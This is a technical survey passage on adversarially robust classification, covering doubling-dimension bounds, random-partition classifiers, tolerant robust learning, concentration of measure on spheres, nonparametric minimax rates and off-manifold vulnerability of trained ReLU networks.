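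Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, compare volumes to show that 5^d half-size balls are enough to cover a ball in d dimensions, so the doubling dimension D is at most about 2.32d. The same argument shows that D is at most about 2.32k for a k-dimensional subspace, whichever norm is used to measure the adversary's perturbations.

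A curved manifold looks flat only at small scales, so for manifolds they count only balls of radius up to some limit t. At that scale, a k-dimensional manifold has D of order k under two conditions:

- t is at most 1/(2κ), where κ bounds how sharply the manifold bends (for a circle of radius R, κ = 1/R);
- no ball of radius up to t contains more than 2^(O(k)) separate pieces of the manifold.

Low curvature is not enough without the second condition. A bundle of evenly spaced parallel lines in d dimensions has k = 1 and no curvature, but the number of lines that pass through a ball much wider than the spacing is exponential in d, so D is of order d at that scale. Similarly, a tightly wound Swiss roll behaves like a solid block at scales larger than the distance between its layers.

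### Voting inside random cells

Głuch and Urbanke start with a classifier f that has low standard risk but may not be robust. They split the space at random into cells of diameter at most t. The new classifier g assigns each input x the majority label that f gives to the data in x's cell.

If the classes are at least t apart, each cell contains data of only one class. Then g mislabels a cell only if f errs on at least half of the data in it, so the standard risk of g is at most twice that of f. If the classes are closer than t in places, let S(t) be the smallest share of the data whose removal leaves them at least t apart. This closeness adds at most 2S(t) to the bound on the risk of g. The lowest robust risk that any classifier can reach at budget ε is S(2ε).

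Because g gives one answer throughout a cell, the adversary gains nothing unless a cell wall cuts the ε-ball around x. Let q bound the probability of a cut at every x. Averaged over the random choice of cells,

RR(g) ≤ 2·SR(f) + 2S(t) + q.

A random partition with such a bound is called padded. Fixed cells also keep the errors of f from spreading, because an error affects only the vote in its own cell. Errors can spread under randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over random noise around each input. Głuch and Urbanke construct data on which smoothing raises the standard risk from at most e^(−0.01d) to at least 25%, because one small region of errors changes the vote at a vast number of other inputs.

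### How often a wall cuts the ball

The simplest cells are cubes of side t/√d on a randomly shifted grid. Along each of the d axes, a wall cuts the ball with probability 2ε√d/t, so

q ≤ 2d^1.5·ε/t.

Ball carving does better. It uses centres chosen from the data's support (the set on which the data lie) so that they are at least t/4 apart and every point of the support is within t/4 of a centre. The algorithm draws one radius R at random between t/4 and t/2 and puts the centres in random order. It then goes through the centres in that order, assigning to each one every unassigned point within distance R.

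To bound q, fix an input x and assume ε ≤ t/4. Only centres within 3t/4 of x can reach its ε-ball. Let there be m of these, numbered by distance from x. The j-th centre can cut the ball only if R falls within ε of its distance from x, which has probability at most 8ε/t. (The paper has 4ε/t, a slip that affects only the constant.) It must also come before the j − 1 nearer centres in the random order, because at this R each of them would reach the ball too and claim some or all of it first. The probability of that is 1/j. Adding up over the centres gives

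q ≤ (8ε/t)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) ≤ (8ε/t)·(1 + ln m).

Since the centres are at least t/4 apart, m is at most exponential in D, and the logarithm makes q of order D·ε/t. For flat k-dimensional data, comparing volumes gives m ≤ 7^k, which leads to these figures:

| Partition | Bound on q | Gap t that keeps q at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes, d = 3,072 | 2d^1.5·ε/t | 3.4 million × ε |
| Ball carving, data filling all 3,072 dimensions | 8(1 + 1.95d)·ε/t | 480,000 × ε |
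| Ball carving, flat data with k = 20 | 8(1 + 1.95k)·ε/t | 3,200 × ε |

A robust classifier exists whenever the gap exceeds 2ε, so even with k = 20 the guarantee only covers budgets up to about 1/1,600 of the largest that a robust classifier could tolerate.

These figures are pessimistic because every cut counts as a loss, even though a cut does harm only if the ball around x reaches another cell with the wrong label. Suppose f is perfect, the classes are at least t apart and ε < t/2. If the ball reaches a cell that contains data, the centre of that cell lies within t/2 + ε < t of x, so it belongs to x's class and ball carving gives the cell the right label. Cuts matter when f makes errors, because a mislabelled cell can lie close to many inputs in other cells.

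Głuch and Urbanke examine this effect on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, for which k = d − 1. Their bound here is 2·SR(f) plus a term of order dε, so the budget they can guarantee shrinks like 1/d. They argue that other classifiers with the same standard risk can hardly do better, because an adversary who can move inputs by ε enlarges a region of errors by a factor of about (1 + ε)^d. For a fixed error rate, that estimate is too high. Spherical caps grow most slowly, and a cap covering 1% of the unit sphere must expand by a distance of about 1.05/√d to cover 10%. The best classifiers with that error rate can therefore withstand budgets of order 1/√d, which exceeds the guarantee by a factor of order √d.

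An adversary may know f and the algorithm but not the random cells. If g draws new cells for every query, a budget of order t/√d is then safe in d dimensions, compared with t/d for ball carving, because the partition only has to keep two given points together rather than a whole ball.

### Two crossing circles, and points off the support

In their low-dimensional example, the two classes are circles of radius 1 in a single plane of a d-dimensional space, with centres 1 apart. The circles cross at two points, so no classifier has zero robust risk at any positive budget. For small t, S(t) is about 0.37t, so the best possible robust risk is about 0.74ε. With D of order 1, the bound on RR(g) is 2·SR(f) plus terms of order t and ε/t. Setting t = √ε makes both terms of order √ε, which is well above the best possible robust risk when ε is small but does not depend on d.

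The paper's definition of robust risk allows every perturbation of length up to ε, including those that push an input off the circles. But the paper defines the partition only on the support of the data, and the balls in the padding condition are balls within the support. On a literal reading, points off the support belong to no cell and g has no value there, so the guarantee covers only perturbations that stay on the support.

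Ball carving closes this gap if each centre's cell can include points anywhere in the full d-dimensional space. The proof then works unchanged, because it uses only distances between x and the centres. The first carving ball to meet the ε-ball around x either contains all of it or cuts it. If it does not cut the ε-ball, every perturbed point is in the same cell as x, whether or not that point lies on the support. The centres still lie on the support, so m still depends on the doubling dimension of the data. The paper does not spell out this extension, but with it the guarantee covers off-manifold perturbations without increasing m.

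The original input x must still lie on the support. If the data have Gaussian noise in all d coordinates, the support is the whole space and D is of order d. Głuch and Urbanke also suggest a more efficient version of g that evaluates f at random points of the cell instead of at data points. They can't prove a guarantee for it, because f may behave arbitrarily away from the data.

The learner needs labels only to train f, so robustness requires no extra labels. Finding the majority in each of Q cells takes about Q/SR(f) unlabelled examples, up to logarithmic factors. Ball carving has as many cells as centres, and that number is exponential in k. The number of unlabelled examples therefore grows exponentially in k, as the number of labelled examples does for the nearest-neighbour cover. For a square of side 20 with t = 2, there can be about 1,850 centres, so a classifier with 1% standard risk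 needs around 185,000 unlabelled examples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### Comparing with a slightly larger budget

Tolerant robust learning compares the learner with the best classifier at a budget larger by a small, fixed fraction. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, take a class H of classifiers with VC dimension v and a tolerance s > 0. The learner's robust risk at budget ε must be at most α above the lowest robust risk in H at budget (1 + s)ε. With s = 0.1, for example, the learner's robust risk at budget 1 is compared with the lowest robust risk in H at budget 1.1.

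Without tolerance, the general sample bounds are much larger. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, restate their earlier bound of order 2^v/α for arbitrary perturbation sets. They also show that the VC dimension v can far exceed the number of examples needed. In one example, inputs have infinitely many coordinates and the adversary can set all but k of them to any value. Linear classifiers then have infinite VC dimension, but a learner that deletes the corrupted coordinates needs only about k examples.

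A one-dimensional case shows how tolerance helps. Suppose one class is at −1 on a line, the other is at +1, and the adversary can move each point by any distance less than 1. The only robust threshold is 0, and a learner working from randomly perturbed examples has no chance of finding it. If the classes are instead at −1.1 and +1.1, every threshold between −0.1 and 0.1 is robust.

The simpler of Ashtiani and colleagues' two learners moves each training example to a random point within (1 + s)ε and trains an ordinary classifier from H on the result. At test time, it takes a majority vote of that classifier over the ball of radius sε around the input. For any perturbed input within ε of x, this voting ball lies inside the ball of radius (1 + s)ε around x. In d-dimensional Euclidean space, it fills a share (s/(1 + s))^d of the larger ball. If the trained classifier errs on less than a third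 of that share, it cannot lose any of the votes. Training to such a low error rate takes, up to constants,

(v/α)·(1 + 1/s)^(cD)

examples, where c is a constant. The proof requires some classifier in H to have zero robust risk at budget (1 + s)ε.

Their other learner needs only

v·D·log(1 + 1/s)/α

examples under the same assumption, up to logarithms, or the same expression with α² in place of α if no classifier in H is perfect. It combines many classifiers by boosting, a method of weighted training rounds in which the error on the training data falls exponentially with the number of rounds. Reaching an error rate exponentially small in D therefore takes a number of rounds only linear in D. About v training examples determine each round's classifier, so a small part of the sample determines the final vote, and classifiers with this property generalise well.

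In both bounds, D is the doubling dimension of the whole input space, which contains the perturbation balls. D doesn't depend on the dimension of the data, so it is of order d even when the data lie on a single curve in pixel space. With s = 0.1 and d = 3,072, the factor 11^d in the exponential bound has 3,200 digits, while d·log 11 is about 7,400.

A learner that knows the data manifold can reduce D. For a subspace and an ℓ2 adversary, the projection lemma lets the learner work with k-dimensional perturbation balls, so the linear bound becomes order v·k·log(1 + 1/s)/α. For a curved manifold, the learner can replace each perturbed input with the nearest point on the manifold. By the triangle inequality, that point is within 2ε of the original input, so a tolerant learner that works on the manifold at budget 2ε is robust at ε in the full space. The guarantee then covers only half the budget,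 but D falls to order k if the manifold meets the two conditions on curvature and separate pieces.

### Simpler learners and later bounds

Boosting over perturbation balls is hard to put into practice. Robust empirical risk minimization is much simpler. It picks the classifier in H that makes the fewest robust errors on the training set. Without tolerance, this can fail even when v is finite. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) shows that with tolerance, a modified version succeeds for classes that satisfy a regularity condition. Its sample bound is linear in v, d and log(1/s).

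Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, remove the regularity condition. Their learner applies robust empirical risk minimization at budget (1 + s)ε and then takes a majority vote over balls of radius sε. If some classifier in H has zero robust risk at the larger budget, it needs about

v·(log v + d·log(1 + 1/s))/α

examples, up to further logarithms. A learner that must output a member of H cannot always succeed, even with tolerance and v = 1, so some step like the final vote is necessary.

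The proof replaces each perturbation ball with a finite set of N points, with at least one in every sizeable region of errors in the ball. Checking robustness on N points instead of one raises the relevant VC dimension from v to at most about v·log N. N is exponential in d, so log N is linear in d. This is why d appears in the bound, but it does not show that robust learning needs that many examples. For linear classifiers, v = d + 1, so the bound is of order d², while the VC argument of Cullina and colleagues gives order d.

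With unlabelled data, a learner can need far fewer labelled examples. The 2025 paper gives a learner that uses about v·d·log(1 + 1/s)/α unlabelled examples to list one candidate classifier for each way that H can robustly label them. It then uses labelled examples to choose among the candidates. The number of labelled examples depends on how many inputs H can robustly label in every possible way, and only logarithmically on d. For linear classifiers and data on a k-dimensional subspace, H can do this for at most k + 1 inputs. But the algorithm goes through all 2^n labellings of n unlabelled examples, so the result shows how many examples are enough but doesn't provide a practical method.

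Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*, replace the doubling dimension with a covering number in a related problem. Their learner labels T inputs one at a time and competes with the best classifier in H when an adversary may shift each input by up to ε. Its expected number of mistakes exceeds that classifier's by at most

√(T·v·log(eN/v)),

where N is now the number of ε-balls needed to cover the set of possible inputs. For the unit ball in d dimensions, log N is of order d·log(1/ε). If all inputs come from a fixed k-dimensional manifold, it is of order k·log(1/ε) for small ε. They prove that for every input space some class H makes the bound tight, so the dependence on log N is unavoidable in general. However, the adversary shifts inputs only for the competing classifier, while the learner sees them unperturbed. If the learner had to label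 perturbed inputs as well, the balls would have to cover the tube around the manifold, and log N could again grow with d.

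## Costs that still grow with the intrinsic dimension

Robust learning can remain very difficult even when the intrinsic dimension k replaces the ambient dimension d. For some data, the number of examples and the size of the network both grow exponentially with k, although a flat boundary separates the classes and ordinary learning is easy. If the data manifold resembles a high-dimensional sphere, even a tiny set of errors lies close to most inputs. The geometry of the classes can also contribute to the robust risk, and more data cannot remove that part.

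### Easy classes that need huge networks

In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues construct classes that a hyperplane separates perfectly but that no ReLU network of moderate size can classify robustly. Each unit in such a network outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs. The data lie in the unit cube. The classes are at least 2γ apart in the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm, and the perturbation budget ε can be any fixed fraction of γ, so a robust classifier exists.

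The construction places inputs on a grid in the first d − 1 coordinates. Each of these coordinates takes K evenly spaced values, where K is 1/(2γ) rounded down, so the grid has K^(d−1) positions. Each position holds one input, whose label can be chosen freely. The input's last coordinate is slightly above ½ if the label is +1 and slightly below ½ if it is −1, so a classifier that only compares the last coordinate with ½ makes no errors. But the adversary can move the last coordinate of every input to exactly ½, so the label can no longer be determined from it. A robust classifier must therefore encode the label of each grid position separately.

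Networks of a given size can do this for every choice of labels only if their VC dimension is at least K^(d−1). To bound the size, the proof embeds all networks with M weights in a single network with about M³ weights, whose VC dimension is at most of order M⁶, up to logarithms. So M must be at least of order K^((d−1)/6), which is about 10⁵¹² when γ = 0.05 and d = 3,072. Allowing a few errors hardly reduces the required size, because networks that get 90% of the positions right for every labelling still need a VC dimension of at least 0.05·K^(d−1).

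The same grid also requires a huge number of examples, although Li and colleagues do not count them. Suppose the labels are random, all positions are equally likely and the adversary moves every input to ½. A learner can then only guess at positions missing from its training set, so its expected robust risk is at least

½·(1 − n/K^(d−1)).

Without an adversary, on the order of d/α² examples are enough to reach a standard risk of α. The d/n bound for robust linear classification doesn't apply here, because it assumes that some linear classifier is robust.

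If only the first k coordinates vary and the others stay at zero, the same argument gives K^(k−1) positions. With k = 20 and γ = 0.05, the learner needs on the order of 10¹⁹ examples. Every learner faces this exponential growth in k on this grid, so the growth that the covering counts showed is not specific to the nearest-neighbour rule. However, this result depends on neighbouring positions having unrelated labels, and image classes may be much more regular.

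Fitting only the training set robustly takes far fewer weights. For N training inputs and a budget below γ/2, a network with about N·d weights is enough, up to logarithmic factors. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, N·d is about 154 million. Li and colleagues conjecture that limited network size, rather than a flaw in training algorithms, explains why adversarial training can fit the training set and still fail on new images. Their construction does not settle this, because on the grid a learner with too few examples would show the same gap however large its network was.

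### What a low-dimensional manifold saves

To show that a large enough network suffices, Li and colleagues start from a score built on distances. Let a be the distance from x to the +1 class and b the distance to the −1 class, and let

s(x) = (b − a)/(b + a).

If an adversary moves a positive input by at most ε, then a ≤ ε and b ≥ 2γ − ε, so the score s is still at least 1 − ε/γ. A network that approximates s with error below 1 − ε/γ therefore has zero robust risk. The score changes by at most 1/γ per unit of distance, so the network can approximate it piece by piece on cells of width about γ − ε. Covering the cube takes about (1/(γ − ε))^d cells, and the network needs about as many weights.

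When the data lie on a k-dimensional manifold, the approximation only has to be accurate there. For smooth, compact manifolds of limited curvature that divide into suitably simple patches, the theorem gives a network size of at most about

(√d/(γ − ε))^(c·k·log d)

for ℓ∞ perturbations, where c is a constant. The paper summarises this as exponential in k, but d is still present in both the base and the exponent. For fixed γ and ε, the logarithm of the size is of order k(log d)². For k = 20, that is about 1,300 when d = 3,072, compared with order d for the bound without a manifold, so the unstated constants could cancel the saving. For ImageNet-sized inputs, the corresponding figures are about 2,800 and 150,528, and the saving is more convincing.

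The theorem also covers only on-manifold perturbations, so the network may give wrong answers elsewhere in the tube. For a linear subspace and an ℓ2 adversary, one extra linear layer that projects onto the subspace fixes this. For a curved manifold, the network would have to approximate the map to the nearest point on the manifold, and the size bound does not include this approximation.

The matching lower bound applies to compact manifolds with non-negative Ricci curvature, a kind of curvature that is positive on spheres and zero in flat space. Each such manifold contains two classes, 2γ apart in ℓ∞, that require at least order

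(1/(2γ·√(d/k)))^(k/2)

weights for low robust risk. This is exponential in k when γ is small, but the factor √(d/k) makes the bound weak for images. With k = 20 and d = 3,072, it exceeds 1 only for γ below 0.04. If γ equals the common CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, it is about 12 weights, ignoring constants.

This bound also doesn't isolate the effect of requiring robustness, because the classes on the manifold may be hard to classify even without an adversary. Li and colleagues prove that ordinary classification in d dimensions can require a network of exponential size even when the classes are separated. The grid in k coordinates gives a cleaner comparison, because a single linear unit achieves perfect standard accuracy on it, while robust classification requires at least order K^((k−1)/6) weights.

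### A tiny error rate on a high-dimensional sphere

The grid is hard because its labels are irregular. High-dimensional distributions also tend to lie close to every set of moderate probability. This tendency, called concentration of measure, causes a different problem even for very simple classes.

Each coordinate of a random point on a unit sphere of dimension k is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√k. Suppose a classifier errs on 0.1% of the sphere. By the isoperimetric inequality, the errors are farthest from the other points if they form a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by more than 3.09 standard deviations with probability 0.1%, so the cap starts at height 3.09/√k. Half the sphere lies above height zero and is therefore within about 3.09/√k of the cap. At least half the sphere is also within that distance of any other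 error set of the same size.

| k | Distance from half the points to a 0.1% error set, at most | Highest error rate that can leave half the points safe at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.52 | 0.15% |
| 100 | 0.31 | 3 in 10 million |
| 500 | 0.14 | below 10⁻²⁸ |
| 3,072 | 0.056 | below 10⁻¹⁶⁸ |

The Gaussian approximation slightly overstates these figures. Bounds quoted in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) imply that for k = 35, a cap starting at height 0.5 has a probability of at most 0.11%, whereas the approximation gives 0.15%. The exact distance for a 0.1% error set is 0.51, while the approximation gives 0.52.

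Two random points on the sphere are typically √2 apart. A distance of 0.52 to the error set is more than a third of that, while a distance of 0.056 is only 4% of it. A low intrinsic dimension therefore helps a good deal, but for a fixed budget, the error rate must still fall exponentially as the intrinsic dimension k grows. If the error rate fell in proportion to 1/n, the number of examples n would have to grow exponentially in k.

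Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. They used the concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 that Głuch and Urbanke later borrowed, with d = 500 and so k = 499. Their attack moved the point back to its original sphere after each gradient step, so every adversarial example was a valid input with a known label.

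A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. The attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The attack found no errors in networks trained with d below 100, although it could have missed some.

They also trained 60 networks with three architectures and training sets ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. For every network whose error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to an error was close to the average distance to a cap of the same probability. These networks were therefore about as robust as their error rates allowed. The attack does not always find the nearest error, so the true distances could be somewhat shorter.

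### More data for robustness on the spheres

One of the architectures shows how a classifier can be almost perfect on random inputs and still easy to fool. It squares its hidden units, and after a rotation of the input its decision boundary is the ellipsoid

α₁z₁² + … + α_d z_d² = 1.

The classifier is perfect exactly when every α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. On a random input, the squares are spread over all d coordinates and the sum depends mostly on the average α, so individual values can fall outside this range without causing an error. An adversary can concentrate a point of the inner sphere on one coordinate with α > 1, which puts the point outside the network's ellipsoid.

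With one million training points, most of the 500 coefficients were outside the permitted range, although the estimated error rate was at most about 10⁻¹¹. With 50 million points, all 500 were inside the range and the classifier was perfect. For this architecture and training method, robustness on this data therefore needed more than a million examples, while a million were more than enough for standard accuracy. The experiment tested only one dimension, so it does not show how the gap grows with k.

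Other learners do far worse or far better on the same spheres. Two random points on the outer sphere are typically 1.3·√2, or 1.84, apart, while a point on the outer sphere is typically 1.64 from one on the inner sphere. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out that the nearest-neighbour rule therefore assigns almost everything to the inner sphere unless the training set is exponentially large. The paper derives features from the distances among N training points, which cluster around different values on the two spheres. With high probability, these features map each sphere to a single value, except for a share of the points that is N times an exponentially small number. An exceptional set this small is compatible with concentration of measure, and the limit does not apply to a classifier with no errors. A classifier whose boundary is the sphere of radius 1.15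 makes no errors and withstands any ℓ2 budget below 0.15.

### Manifolds that do not behave like spheres

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, extends the result beyond spheres. The theorem requires each class to satisfy a transport inequality, which limits how far probability has to move to turn the class's distribution into a similar one. Its parameter σ acts as the natural noise level of the class. Gaussian distributions satisfy the inequality, and so do uniform distributions on compact manifolds with positive Ricci curvature. If a classifier errs on a share q of the class, an adversary who moves inputs along the manifold can fool it on many of them once the budget exceeds

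σ·√(2·log(1/q)).

For q = 0.1%, this is 3.7σ. At a budget 2σ larger, the classifier's accuracy on the class is at most 14%. On the unit sphere, σ is about 1/√k, which gives the same dependence on dimension as the cap calculation.

In flat space, an ℓ∞ budget smaller by a factor of √d is not always enough to fool an imperfect classifier, although Dohmatob also claims that it is. Suppose a class is a standard Gaussian in d = 3,072 dimensions and a classifier errs on it only when the first coordinate exceeds 3.09, which happens 0.1% of the time. An ℓ∞ adversary needs a budget of 3.09 to fool the classifier on half the inputs, whereas the claimed threshold is 0.07.

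Unlike the sphere, a real class may vary much more in some directions than in others. σ then reflects the direction with the most variation, and errors can lie far out in that direction. For a Gaussian class, σ is the largest standard deviation, however many small ones there are. A class may also consist of separate pieces. If a rare type of image makes up 0.1% of a class and lies far from the rest, a classifier can misclassify every image of that type while all the other images stay far from an error. The transport inequality fails for such a class.

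Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set for MNIST by cutting off 1% of the images along the direction in which the images vary most. The average distance from an image to that set was 6.59. They also trained a convolutional network that erred on 0.7% of images, and the average distance to one of its errors was only 1.3. The geometry of MNIST therefore allows errors to be about five times as far away at a similar error rate, so concentration of measure does not explain most of that network's vulnerability.

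### Errors that more data cannot remove

In the settings so far, the classes did not overlap and a perfect classifier was possible. When the label of an input is uncertain, some robust error can remain even if the data distribution is known exactly. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, separate this error from the error caused by limited data.

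Let η(x) be the probability that an input x has the label +1. The classifier with the lowest standard risk predicts +1 wherever η(x) exceeds ½. Zhang and colleagues measure excess risk as a classifier's robust risk minus this lowest standard risk. Up to a factor of 2, it equals the ordinary excess risk plus the probability that the classifier's prediction changes within distance ε of a random input.

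Two exponents describe the problem. The smoothness β says how quickly η can change, with β = 1 meaning that a step of length t changes η by at most a constant times t. The margin exponent a limits how many inputs are ambiguous, because η may be within t of ½ with probability at most of order t^a. For equal smoothness in all coordinates and an ℓ2 budget, the best guarantee that any learner can give over all such distributions is an excess risk of order

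n^(−β(1+a)/(2β+d)) + A(ε),

where A(ε) = ε^(β(1+a)/(β+1)) if aβ < 1, and A(ε) = ε otherwise, apart from a logarithm when aβ = 1 and β > 1.

The first term is the statistical cost, which is present even without an adversary. A learner can estimate η by local averages, or local polynomials when β > 1, in cells of width h. The estimate has bias of order h^β. Each cell contains about nh^d examples, so the random error is of order 1/√(nh^d). The best h makes the total error of order n^(−β/(2β+d)). This error matters only where η is within about that distance of ½, which is why the power 1 + a appears.

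With β = a = 1, the statistical term is n^(−2/(2+d)). Ignoring constants, reducing it to 0.1 takes 10¹¹ examples for d = 20 and 10¹⁵³⁷ for d = 3,072. A million examples reduce it to 0.28 for d = 20 and 0.99 for d = 3,072.

The attack term A(ε) arises where η briefly crosses ½. Suppose η dips below ½ over an interval of width h. If the classifier ignores the dip, it is wrong on that interval, where η differs from ½ by about h^β, and this adds about h^(β+1) to the risk. If it follows the dip, the adversary can push nearby inputs across the new boundary, which adds about ε. The two amounts are equal at h = ε^(1/(β+1)). When aβ < 1, the margin condition allows about h^(aβ−1) dips of that width, and multiplying this number by ε gives A(ε). For β = 1, a = ½ and ε = 0.01, the attack term is about 0.03, or about three times ε.

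More data cannot remove this term, which Zhang and colleagues show has the same order even when the learner knows the distribution. It therefore limits the achievable robustness but does not increase the number of examples needed to get close to that limit. Part of the term arises because they compare robust risk with the lowest standard risk rather than the lowest robust risk.

Aiming for the best standard accuracy can make robustness worse. In one example with d = β = 1, a = ½ and ε = 1/√n, the best robust excess risk is of order n^(−3/8), but a learner that must also attain the optimal standard rate can only reach n^(−1/3). For a million training examples, these rates are about 0.006 and 0.01.

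Differences in smoothness between coordinates can also reduce the effect of d. If η has smoothness β_j in coordinate j, the exponent of the statistical term becomes −(1 + a)/(2 + S), where S is the sum of all the 1/β_j, so very smooth coordinates contribute little to S. With 20 coordinates of smoothness 1 and 3,052 of smoothness 10, S is 325, compared with 3,072 if every coordinate had smoothness 1. The attack term depends only on the least smooth coordinate. The low-dimensional structure here is in the labels, and the inputs still fill the whole cube.

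Regression, where the learner predicts a number instead of a class, has a similar split. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, find that the best average absolute error is of order

n^(−β/(2β+d)) + ε^min(1, β).

For β = 1, the attack term is how much the target function can change over a distance ε. It has the same order whether the adversary can perturb inputs in every direction or only along one fixed line, so in this model the number of directions does not affect the rate. In regression, the best learner averages over a width of at least order ε, compared with ε^(1/(β+1)) in classification. For β = 1 and ε = 0.01, these orders are 0.01 and 0.1. The wider averaging in classification removes small dips that would otherwise create boundaries.

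### From the cube to a manifold

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues does not justify replacing d with k in these rates, because it assumes that the inputs have a density on the whole cube [0, 1]^d that is bounded above and below by positive constants. Data on a manifold of dimension k < d have no such density. The proof uses the density to bound the probability of being close to the decision boundary by the volume of a tube around it. This step fails on a manifold, because a thin tube around a boundary parallel to the data can contain every input.

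A result for manifolds therefore has to control perpendicular perturbations separately. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (2022) proves that if such perturbations never fool a classifier, then for small enough ε,

RR(ε) ≤ SR + RR_on(2ε),

where RR_on counts only perturbations along the manifold. A perturbed input differs from the nearest point on the manifold only in a perpendicular direction, so any error must already occur at that point, which is within 2ε of the original input.

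Rates for learning on manifolds are known for the setting without attacks. Tang and Yang (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Rates for Regression on Manifolds and Distributions*, derive them for estimating how the distribution of an output depends on an input when both lie on low-dimensional manifolds. For robust regression, Peng and Yang (2025), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, prove a theorem that allows input sets other than a cube. They show that the best worst-case error over the whole input set is of the same order as the best error without attacks plus the unavoidable effect of the perturbation. The theorem therefore covers manifolds, but only for perturbations that stay on them, and their worked examples use the cube.

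For classification, a short argument gives a weaker rate that depends on k. It covers off-manifold perturbations, and the learner does not need to know the manifold. Suppose β = 1 and the training inputs are spread fairly evenly over a compact k-dimensional manifold. For each training input, the learner averages the labels of all training inputs within distance h. It then classifies a perturbed input by the average at the nearest training input. Each average uses about nh^k examples, so at the best h every average is within order n^(−1/(2+k)) of the true η, up to logarithms.

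If the training inputs form a δ-cover, that nearest one is within 2ε + δ of the original input. The classifier therefore gives the best possible answer unless η at the original input is within order ε + n^(−1/(2+k)) of ½, since δ is smaller than the second term. By the margin condition, the excess risk is at most of order

(ε + n^(−1/(2+k)))^a,

again up to logarithms. The ambient dimension does not appear. For a = 1, the attack term has the same order as in the cube, but the statistical term falls only half as fast as n^(−2/(2+k)), the rate that replacing d with k would suggest. With k = 20, reducing it to 0.1 takes about 10²² examples under this bound, compared with 10¹¹ at the faster rate.

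## What trained networks do away from the data manifold

The learners whose sample requirements depend on k all limit what an off-manifold perturbation can do, for example by projecting onto a subspace or by using the nearest training input. Ordinary training does not impose such a limit. It lowers the loss on the training inputs, and if those inputs lie on a low-dimensional set, the loss does not depend on the network's outputs elsewhere. A network can therefore reach low standard risk with a number of examples that depends on k, yet remain vulnerable to off-manifold perturbations however many more examples it is trained on.

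### Weights that training never changes

The simplest example is a linear classifier sign⟨w, x⟩ trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−y⟨w, x⟩)), with data on a k-dimensional subspace V. The weight vector w is the sum of a part a inside V and a part b perpendicular to V. Each step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to w. These inputs all lie in V, so training changes only a, and b keeps its random starting value however many examples are drawn from V. Because b is perpendicular to V, it has no effect on clean data.

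An adversary can use b. Moving x a distance t along b, in the direction that opposes the current answer, changes the score by t‖b‖. The answer flips at

t = |⟨a, x⟩| / ‖b‖.

With a common choice of starting weights, each entry has standard deviation 1/√d, so ‖b‖ is about √((d − k)/d). For d = 3,072 and k = 20, this is just under 1. An input with a score of 2 (88% confidence) then flips after a perturbation of length 2. If the same input lies 20 from the decision boundary within V, an attack that stays in V must be ten times as long.

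Longer training helps, but very slowly. As the score grows, the gradient of the logistic loss shrinks like e^(−score), so the score grows only like the logarithm of the number of steps. At a fixed step size, reaching t = 20 takes tens of millions of times as many steps as reaching t = 2.

### Two-layer networks on a subspace

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extend this argument to networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU units:

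N(x) = u₁·max(0, ⟨w₁, x⟩) + … + u_m·max(0, ⟨w_m, x⟩).

The sign of N(x) is the predicted label. The vectors w_i start as Gaussian noise with variance 1/d in each coordinate, and gradient descent trains them on the logistic loss. The output weights u_i are each chosen at random to be +1/√m or −1/√m and then stay fixed. The data lie on V, and the theorems hold for any number of examples, however they are arranged within V.

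On data in V, a unit's output depends only on the part of w_i inside V. Training therefore never changes the perpendicular part, ŵ_i, which stays independent of everything that happens in training. At a data point where a share p of the units is active, the gradient of N perpendicular to V is a sum of pm independent random vectors, and its squared length is about p(d − k)/d. By the first theorem, the squared length is at least half that value with probability at least 1 − e^(−(d−k)/16). For d = 3,072, k = 20 and half the units active, this means the gradient's length is at least about 0.5.

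A large gradient does not prove that a nearby input has a different label, because units can switch on or off along the way. The second theorem deals with this by choosing a particular direction. It adds up the ŵ_i of all units with negative output weights and subtracts those of all units with positive ones. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so a move in this direction raises the input to every negative unit and lowers the input to every positive one. The output falls until its sign changes. The same direction works for every data point with a positive label, and its reverse for those with a negative label. With high probability, the required length is at most

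8√2·(|N(x)|/p′)·√(d/(d − k)),

where p′ is the share of units that are active at x and have an output weight opposite in sign to N(x).

The last factor is 10 when k is 99% of d, 1.4 when k is half of d, and 1.003 when k = 20 and d = 3,072. Once k is well below d, increasing the codimension further hardly shortens the attack in absolute terms. The attack does become short relative to the input, whose length is of order √d if each coordinate has size about 1. For training points closest to the boundary, the output grows at most like a power of log d, because the loss gradient shrinks and training effectively stops.

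The constants are too large for the bound to be very informative about real images. With p′ = ¼ and an output of 2, it allows a perturbation as long as 90, while any two CIFAR-10 images are at most 55 apart. The theorem also requires d − k ≥ 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which for k = 20 limits the network to 8 hidden units for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image and about 200 for inputs the size of an ImageNet image. Melamed and colleagues regard this condition as a limitation of their proof technique.

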